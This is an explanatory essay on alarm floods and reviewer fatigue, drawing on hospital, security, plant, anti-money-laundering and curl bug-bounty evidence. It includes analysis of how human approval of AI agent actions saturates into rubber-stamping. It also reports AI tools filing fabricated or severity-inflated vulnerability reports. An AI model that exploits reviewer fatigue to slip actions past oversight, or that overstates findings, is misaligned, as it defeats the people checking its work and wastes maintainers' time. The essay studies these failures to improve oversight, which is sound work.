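# Alarm floods and reviewer fatigue: how too many alarms weaken oversight

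## What an alarm is for and how alarms fail

Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows long exposure to worthless alarms. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that come faster than the person on duty can handle. Industrial convention sets the threshold at more than ten in ten minutes. Both happen wherever people depend on equipment to direct their attention, such as in refinery control rooms, hospital wards, and security operations centres (SOCs), where staff watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. People who approve the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves, now face the same problems. Real warnings go unread because there are too many others, and making a monitoring system more sensitive to improve safety can lead people to catch fewer real dangers.

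A monitor is any person, rule or program that scans a stream of events and flags some of them. An alarm is the resulting signal, which calls on someone to look or act. Security staff usually call this an "alert". Engineers define "alarm" more narrowly. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, a page from the industrial safety consultancy exida, quotes the two main standards for process plants, which reserve the word for an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By that definition, a message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, even if it is loud. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The US National Institutes of Health, in *Alarm Management* (2022), describe an alarm as "an intentional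 interruption". An alarm takes attention away from other work, so it should matter more than the work it interrupts.

### From event to action

Suppose the blood oxygen of a patient in intensive care drops. The drop is the event. A clip on the patient's finger, the detector, measures the oxygen level, and the bedside monitor compares the reading with a threshold, say 90%. If the reading is below the threshold, an alarm sounds and joins a queue of others from the same bed and neighbouring ones. A nurse, the reviewer, hears it and decides whether the patient is in trouble or the clip has slipped. The action that follows may be giving oxygen, calling a doctor or putting the clip back.

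Most of the trade-offs in an alarm come from setting its threshold. A limit close to the normal range gives the reviewer more time to respond, but more harmless fluctuations cross it. The time needed depends on the work. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's guidance for chemical plants, *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* reports that intensive care staff commonly leave limits at the manufacturer's presets or keep those from the previous shift, and that badly set limits are a leading cause of very high alarm rates.

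A security operations center (SOC) has the same chain with more people. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates the work of generating alerts from the later work of screening them. Junior analysts do the triage, sorting alarms by urgency before anyone investigates them fully. Escalation passes an alarm or a decision to a more senior or more capable reviewer. Some decisions also need a quorum, a minimum number of people who must take part or agree before the decision counts.

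People may also suppress alarms, which means deliberately hiding them, delaying them or switching them off. *Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes filtering, which makes a signal unavailable anywhere in the system, from hiding an alarm on the main display while keeping it in a more detailed view. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which means temporarily removing it by hand.

An alarm can reach the right person on time and still fail if that person doesn't notice it or dismisses it without considering it. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts in their record systems. The doctors never noticed some alerts. They recognised others by colour or title and dismissed them half-read, or read them without considering whether they applied to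 the patient. One doctor described the routine as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel".

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the usual way to classify a monitor's results. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains it with the example of a British radar operator in the Second World War, who had to decide whether faint dots on a screen were enemy aircraft or just weather. Calling out the air force was a hit if the dots were aircraft and a false alarm if they were weather. Staying silent was a miss if they were aircraft and a correct rejection if they were weather. A miss could let the enemy destroy British planes on the ground. A false alarm wasted scarce fuel and tired the pilots, leaving them less ready for the next attack.

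The same four outcomes fit any monitor. Imagine one that checks 110 events, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Harmful events (10) | Harmless events (100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (20)** | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
| **Not flagged (90)** | 2 misses | 88 correct rejections |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful (here 10 of 110, or about 9%). The detection rate is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags (12 of 100, or 12%). Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful (8 of 20, or 40%).

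People often confuse the last two measures. In this example the false-alarm rate is 12%, but 60% of the alarms are false. The false-alarm rate divides by all the harmless events, most of which the reviewer never sees, while precision divides by only the alarms, which the reviewer sees. As harmful events become rarer, the gap widens between the false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that are false.

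Filling in such a table for a real system is hard. Poncette, Wunderlich and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, analysed 93 days of alarm logs from a 21-bed unit in Germany and could not calculate precision, because the logs did not record which alarms were true. The bottom row is even harder to fill in, because a miss leaves no entry in an alarm log.

### Four different faults

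A monitor that flags a harmless event can be making one of two mistakes. A false alarm, in the strict sense, reports a condition that is absent. In intensive care, clearing a patient's airway or turning the patient over can disturb a sensor enough to cause one. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief drop in oxygen. A better sensor would prevent false alarms but not nuisance alarms.

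Published figures often combine false alarms with non-actionable ones. *Staff perspectives* cites studies in which up to 99% of alarms were "either non-actionable or false", but a hospital can't tell from that figure whether to replace its sensors or change its alarm limits. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports a more useful, older count by Lawless, in which staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days. They judged 1,481 of them false and attributed another 576 to their own handling of patients. Only 119, about one in eighteen, led to a change in treatment. Pausing the alarms before touching a patient might have prevented most of the 576 but would not have reduced the number of false alarms.

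Repeated alarms are a separate fault, because they add nothing even though the first alarm may be vital. A tank level that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times, which engineers call chattering. Repeats are common in medical software too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 5,000 reminders and drug warnings a year. Between a quarter and a third of these alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient within the year.

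In a burst, every alarm may be true, new and important, but there are too many to read. One equipment failure in a plant can trigger alarms on everything connected to it. Average alarm rates don't show these bursts. The German unit averaged 152.5 alarms per bed per day, or one about every nine and a half minutes, which is close to the long-run rate the IChemE guidance sets as a target for one operator's console. But Poncette and colleagues also counted about 70 floods a day across the unit's 21 beds, each with at least ten alarms from a single bed within ten minutes.

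### Overload and fatigue

Overload occurs when alarms arrive faster than the reviewer can read them. Some go unread however much the reviewer trusts them, but the problem ends when the burst does, within minutes. Fatigue builds over weeks, as a reviewer who has opened hundreds of worthless alarms learns to expect that the next one won't matter. That expectation persists even when a single alarm sounds and there is plenty of time to read it. Among people who review records or approve requests, the same decline is called audit fatigue and approval fatigue.

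The IChemE Safety Centre uses separate measures for calm periods and upsets. For calm periods, it tracks the average alarm rate and the number of standing alarms, and it warns that poor results lead operators to disbelieve and ignore alarms. For upsets, it tracks the peak alarm rate and the share of time in flood. It expects an operator in a flood to notice that something is wrong but give up on the alarms and look for the cause by other means.

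Researchers in medicine have been less careful with the distinction. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Their own working definition includes both sensory overload and gradual desensitisation, and they note that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "oversight saturation" to describe reviewers being overwhelmed by the volume of AI agent activity. They list rubber-stamping repeated requests as one result.

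Ancker and colleagues used data to test whether overload or desensitisation leads clinicians to accept fewer alerts. They expected overload to reduce acceptance among clinicians with more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. They expected desensitisation to make acceptance of a newly introduced reminder start high and then fall. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% for every five percentage point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of the new reminders did not decline over time.

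This evidence for overload is weaker than it appears, because the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change the alerts anyone received. Repeated alerts counted as a source of overload, but clinicians who had learned that repeats are worthless would produce the same pattern. The test for desensitisation used only six reminders and 46 clinicians, all of whom already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have discounted a new reminder from the start. Responses did decline over time in another setting. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that 178 physicians, whose records system alerted them to patients who might suit a trial, responded to about half of the alerts at first and to between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks.

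Overload can also lead to fatigue. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, based on interviews with intensive care nurses, identifies overload that persists for lack of support as a key trigger. The habit of clicking through alerts without reading them is hard to break. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed started reading alerts again after making a mistake, but one described going back to clicking "yes" once enough time had passed without another mistake.

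### When more alarms catch fewer problems

Two further terms describe the alarms rather than people's responses to them. Over-triggering means that a monitor fires on many events that need no attention. Noise inflation means that worthless alarms increase over time relative to useful ones. Both may cause fatigue and missed alarms, but those effects need separate evidence. A count of alarms per bed measures a ward's noise but doesn't show whether staff have stopped listening. A high dismissal rate also proves little by itself, because dismissals can be correct. Ancker and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and note that they were frequently right to do so.

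What links cause to effect is review capacity, the number of alarms that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. A hit in the two-by-two table means only that the monitor raised an alarm. Catching the problem takes more:

problems caught = harmful events × detection rate × share of real alarms examined in time × share of those judged correctly

Making a monitor more sensitive raises the detection rate, but overload lowers the share of alarms examined in time, and fatigue can lower both of the last two terms. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example can examine 20 alarms properly. The monitor raises 20, and if the reviewer judges them all correctly, the reviewer catches 8 of the 10 harmful events. Someone then lowers the threshold, and the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful events along with 41 harmless ones. The reviewer can now examine only 20 of the 50 alarms. The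 expected catch falls from 8 to 3.6 if nothing distinguishes the real alarms, but rises to 9 if good triage puts them first.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two guards, programs that stop an AI agent's risky actions until a person approves them. One refers five actions a day to its reviewer and the other five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is approving out of habit, though Turan suggests most people would call that guard safer. Turan simulated a reviewer who stayed fully reliable for 25 reviews and then tired. The fewest dangerous actions got past both guard and reviewer when the guard referred 64% of all actions; 42% got through, against 57% when it referred everything. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that extra referrals can let more dangerous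 actions through, but not at what point this happens with real reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point cautiously, saying that with fixed human capacity, reviewing everything "does not guarantee greater detection". The practical question for a control room, a ward or a company running AI agents is when adding alarms reduces the number of real problems caught.

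## Why most alarms about rare events are false

Extra alarms do the most harm when nearly all of them are false, which is normal for rare events even with an accurate monitor. A reviewer needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, but tests measure its detection rate and false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives the precision by combining those two rates with the base rate, which is how often the event occurs.

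Among all events, the share that are both harmful and flagged is the base rate times the detection rate. The share that are harmless but flagged anyway is (1 − base rate) times the false-alarm rate. Every alarm falls into one of these two groups, so:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

### A million events a day

If a monitor checks 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful events and 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%, so a reviewer would have to open about 1,100 alarms on average to find a real one.

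This monitor is quite good at its job. Before it ran, any given event had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and a flagged event has a chance of about 1 in 1,100, which is 90 times higher. Bayes' theorem has a second form that makes this easier to see:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying very small odds by 90 still leaves small odds.

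Better detection would barely help, since even a monitor that caught all 10 harmful events would produce only 10 real alarms among 10,010. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, leaving 9 real alarms among about 1,009. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms a day, or about 9 per million harmless events, which is roughly 1,100 times lower than the original 1% rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the same condition for screening whole populations, where a flag becomes unreliable once the expected number of innocent people flagged is comparable to the number of real targets flagged, and nearly worthless once it is much larger.

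### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to look at a low false-alarm rate and forget how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to software that searches a computer system's records for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

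He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, logging about 1,000,000 records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, an estimate he based on an earlier study of such traces. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, 2 of them intrusions. One security officer, probably with other duties, would handle the alarms.

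With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this site would get about one false alarm a day. Even if the software caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real, and if it caught 70% of intrusions, 58% would be. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would face 100 false alarms a day, and at best about 2% of alarms would be real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on how many intrusions the software catches. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection was limited mainly by how well a system could suppress false alarms, and that a useful system at such a site would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000.

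That figure rests partly on a guess about how many false alarms people will tolerate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer version he published in 2000, he reported that no one had run experiments on this with security officers. He drew instead on research in power stations, mills and ships, and supposed that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

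Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests. Anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting his requirement. He doubted that those results would carry over to real networks, partly because detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the software. He wrote that proving such systems could never be good enough would take as much work as proving they could.

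### How well it has held up

The same arithmetic applies wherever the inputs are similar, and engineers still run into it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still have no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. Ndichu and colleagues count the constraint Axelsson described among the main causes of alert fatigue today.

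The best field evidence comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only about 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. The data come from one site with an unusually open network, but the skew is as extreme as any Axelsson imagined.

The same data complicate Axelsson's argument, because many of the other alerts concerned real events. At least 27% were for attacks that failed. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, which makes them nuisance alarms that a more accurate detector would still raise. Axelsson had assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, but at the supercomputing centre failed attacks alone caused an average of about 20,000 alerts a day. One attacker can set off many alerts, so this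 isn't a count of attackers, but attempts were clearly common there and only successes were rare. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) had already listed the rarity of attacks among the assumptions that researchers should re-examine.

Precision also depends on what counts as one event. A single break-in at the centre, through a badly configured database, set off more than 1,000 alerts, so the share of alerts that are real can differ greatly from the share of incidents that are real. Gates and Taylor describe a detector with a published false-alarm rate of 4% on one dataset and 14% on another. They could not tell whether these were percentages of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, or of whole sessions, and without knowing that, nobody can work out how many false alarms a day to expect.

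Axelsson's claim that false alarms are the limiting factor is less certain than his arithmetic. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alerts, 4 could not be detected from the alerts. A lower false-alarm rate would have made the queue more useful, but it would not have revealed any of those four.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors give each event a score and flag those above a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms by plotting the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at each possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Axelsson illustrates the danger of lax rules with a rule that labels anything with a big red nose a clown, which finds every clown but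 also raises a false alarm for Rudolph the reindeer.

A monitor that flagged events at random would follow the diagonal between those two corners. A better monitor's curve bows above the diagonal, towards the top left. Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its curve, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better monitor with a higher curve.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a lie-detector test. The example assumes a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. With a threshold sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. With a threshold that requires stronger signs of deception, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. This change raises precision, the share of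 people failing the test who are spies, from about 0.5% to about 5%. Even then, roughly 20 loyal employees would fail for every spy caught.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt when guilt is common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people such tests would flag for each guilty one, and found that the base rate affected this ratio far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. It warned that a polygraph that works adequately in criminal investigations may be unsuitable for screening staff.

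The ROC curve also shows why rare events are so hard to monitor. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the monitor's point on the curve. In the million-event example that slope is 90, but it would have to be about 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Only points right beside the vertical axis could give a line that steep, and that part of the curve would be too thin to see on an ordinary plot. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, therefore argue that only the lower left corner of the curve matters when events are rare. The area under the whole curve, a popular summary score, mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would use.

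### Choosing a threshold by cost

High precision can't be the only goal, because a monitor could achieve it by flagging one obvious case a year. The standard solution is to put a cost on each kind of error. Suppose that, given everything the monitor has observed, an event has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the event unflagged costs *p* × *M* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

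*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *F* ÷ *M*

An event is worth flagging when the odds of harm exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, any event with odds of harm above 1 to 10,000 is worth flagging.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In its example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $2,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 3%, even though a payment near that threshold is almost certainly legitimate.

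Rarer harm raises the best threshold for an alarm, while a larger loss from a miss lowers it. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best decision rule depends on these two factors only through their product, compared with the base rate of harmless events multiplied by the loss from a false alarm. If harm becomes 100,000 times rarer and a miss 100,000 times worse, the best threshold stays the same, so a large enough loss from a miss can offset any degree of rarity.

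The million-event monitor is an extreme example. The table compares it with two crude policies, counting the loss from one false alarm as 1.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Use the monitor | 1 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
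| Flag everything | 0 | 999,990 | 999,990 | 999,990 | 999,990 |

If a miss does less harm than about 1,100 false alarms, switching the monitor off does the least harm overall. Above about 990,000 false alarms, flagging every event does the least harm, and the monitor's 90% detection rate no longer matters. The monitor is worth using as it stands only between those two values.

Drummond and Holte calculated how much even the best possible classifier could save compared with always choosing the cheaper default. In one of their examples, the saving was 80% when both kinds of event were equally common. It fell below 50% when one kind was about ten times as common as the other, and below 25% at about fifty to one. They conclude that when rare events do little damage, it is better to wait for them to happen. When the damage is great, they conclude that people should tolerate many false alarms,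 and that showing them the cost calculation may help if they object. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* similarly favors having analysts sift through its flood of false alarms over risking a missed attack.

Turan found the same pull towards flagging everything when testing a guard for AI agents on 125 actions. Turan treated a miss, meaning letting through an action that should have been blocked, as 50 times as bad as a needless referral. Under that weighting, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Avoiding every miss meant referring nearly 100% of the safe actions too. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio and says a less extreme one would have changed the result. In addition, two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so dangerous actions were not rare enough to do much to offset the heavy penalty for a miss.

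All these calculations add up errors as if none affected the others. Drummond and Holte state part of this assumption explicitly, that three errors are three times as bad as one. For alarms, this means that the ten-thousandth review of the day adds no more burden than the first. The calculations also assume that a reviewer judges a real alarm just as well after 10,000 false ones as after none. In the table, "flag everything" has no misses only because someone examines all 1,000,000 events properly. At one minute each, that would take more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts every day.

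Drummond and Holte also differ from Axelsson on this assumption. They treat the harm from a false alarm as fixed, so a sufficiently harmful miss can always justify it. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn from false alarms to ignore every alarm, including the real ones, even when there was time to investigate them all. If he is right, each false alarm also raises the chance of a miss, so greater harm from a miss is a reason to flag less.

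A threshold therefore has to suit the reviewer as well as the detector. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and its human operator as a single system. Designers usually chose the threshold that worked best for the alarm alone. In the model, a different threshold worked better for the alarm and operator together, and adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload brought large gains.

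## Why alarm streams grow noisier over time

Organisations keep adding alarms and rarely remove any, which usually leads to noise inflation. A threshold that suits its reviewer today may therefore not suit them for long. Each new alarm seems sensible to the person who adds it, but the extra work falls on whoever reads the queue.

### Easy to add, hard to remove

*Alarm floods and plant incidents*, a Digital Refining article by the alarm-management vendor ProSys, says that each new alarm was expensive in old plants, whose controls ran on compressed air, but costs nothing in computer-controlled plants. When alarms were expensive, someone had to justify each one, but once software made them free, nobody had to.

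Fear of blame also leads engineers to add alarms. An engineer may be held responsible for an accident that an omitted alarm would have caught, but risks very little by adding a useless one, because nobody can tell which of a thousand useless alarms made a reviewer miss the real one. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes the same imbalance in product warnings. A firm can be sued for omitting a warning, but a superfluous warning has no obvious victim, and customers end up accepting the fine print without reading it.

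Fear of blame also keeps old rules in place, since anyone who removes a rule will look careless if the event it covered then happens. US money laundering law grew this way. Takáts lists the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and five later laws, each of which strengthened enforcement further. Congress passed the last one after the attacks of September 2001.

A rule can grow noisier even if nobody changes it. American banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, though an adjusted threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023. Adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024)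 cites GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these reports through the central database between 2014 and 2023.

### Many monitors on the same events

Organisations also add whole monitors. Suppose 20 of them check the same events, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless event escapes notice only if all 20 stay silent, so:

share of harmless events flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

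In the earlier example of 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them harmful, one such monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. All 20 together would flag about 19,800 harmless events. Even if they caught every harmful event, only about one flagged event in 2,000 would be harmful, though each monitor's owner could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Real monitors are rarely independent, because they tend to look for similar signs. If all 20 made the same mistakes, they would flag only 0.1% of harmless events, but each of those events would set off 20 alarms. The total is about 20,000 false alarms whether or not the monitors overlap. With more overlap, more of those alarms are repeats that software can merge, and someone has fewer separate events to review.

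The extra monitors may add little. If the first one already catches 9 of the 10 harmful events, the other 19 together can catch only one more.

### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

Takáts built a mathematical model of what happens when the authorities punish a monitor for failing to raise an alarm but not for raising false ones. His monitors are banks, which must file a suspicious activity report when they think a transaction may involve money laundering. In the US, banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Takáts cites fines of $24 million to $50 million against three banks in the mid-2000s for failing to file reports, but nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

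The model follows one transfer through five steps:

1. The transfer is either legitimate or, with a small probability, money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal of suspicion, which is usually but not always right.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
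5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

A bank with a low signal will still file a report if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

When fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor transfers at all, to save money. When they are moderate, it monitors and reports only the transfers with a high signal. When they are very high, the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of filing even for transfers that look innocent, so the bank reports everything. The government then knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

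The table shows the effect by applying Takáts's formulas to illustrative numbers. Of 10,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time.

| Fine | Reports filed | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | Laundering cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 9 |
| Moderate | 1,080 | 1 in 12 | 67 |
| Very high | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 9 |

Prosecutions fall because the government puts less work into investigating a transfer when it is less likely to be laundering. After a low signal, a transfer has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the example assumes this justifies only enough work to uncover laundering 1% of the time. By the same formula, a 1 in 100 chance justifies enough work to succeed 9% of the time, and a 1 in 12 chance enough to succeed 74% of the time. If filing a report costs $100, the bank starts reporting everything once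 the fine passes about $8.9 million.

In the model, very high fines do more harm than no fines, because they produce the same number of prosecutions while the banks also pay for monitoring and filing. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which makes it more likely to discover an unreported case, so a given fine already has more effect on the bank. His main remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank pay for diluting everyone else's reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

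The extreme result depends on the government being unable to tell strong reports from weak ones. Real reports contain details that investigators can use to rank them, so the reports remain somewhat informative even when banks file too many.

Takáts's evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious. A few years of national totals aren't enough to separate the effect of fines from other changes, such as a shift in prosecutors' priorities.

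Pressure on banks seems to have had a more favourable effect in Italy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, but it means that a rise in filings alone does not show that banks are crying wolf.

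### How many reports get used

American institutions filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004, according to Takáts. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) reports that they filed 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or 12,870 a day. The law firm OlarteMoure, in *Where Dirty Money Stops*, puts the 2025 total at 4.8 million.

Nobody knows how many of the reports banks file with FinCEN prove useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies "largely do not collect such data". As a result, FinCEN can't give banks full feedback on which reports helped, and banks can't learn to file better ones.

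The available figures count investigations instead of reports. regreport.info's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024) says that about 15.4% of active FBI investigations had links to suspicious activity or currency transaction reports. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, only 11.7% of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a suspicious activity report. Yet Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* says that nearly 80% had a main subject who was mentioned in such reports. Both figures can be true if reports more often help with an investigation than start one.

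Neither figure gives the precision of the reports. Cato estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, which would mean about 310 began with a suspicious activity report. There were 4.8 million such reports that year. Other agencies use the reports too, and an old report may become useful years later, so the true share of useful reports is higher than that comparison suggests.

### AI-written bug reports and the curl project

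Rewarding people for correct alarms can produce the same flood as penalizing them for staying silent, if wrong alarms carry no penalty. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations. In April 2019, the project began a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) that his team had received 477 reports by October 2024, about six a month, and confirmed 73 of them, or roughly 15%. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one.

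In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and the share that the team could confirm fell below 5%. Many were what maintainers call "AI slop", text from a language model that reads like an expert's report but describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Disproving one could take a long time. Stenberg described his countermeasures in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also tried public shaming, which helped but not enough, and banned offenders, who could return the next day under new names.

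The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By then it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. People had repeatedly suggested charging a small fee for each report, similar to Takáts's remedy for banks. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and because a fee would discourage some people who had found real flaws.

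Money alone doesn't explain the flood. Reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year, according to HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty. Reports to curl dropped after its bounty ended, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The project found GitHub's system inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without rewards.

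Reports then arrived faster than ever. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the April rate at about double that of 2025, but the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15% to 16%, its level before the slop. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen a similar change, which suggests that better AI tools mattered more than the end of the bounty. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and its problem was now too many valid reports to fix.

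Over-triggering persists in a different form. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last report was completely wrong. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg calls the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Because most reports identified a real bug but overstated its importance, better fact-checking would have removed only 4 of the 45.

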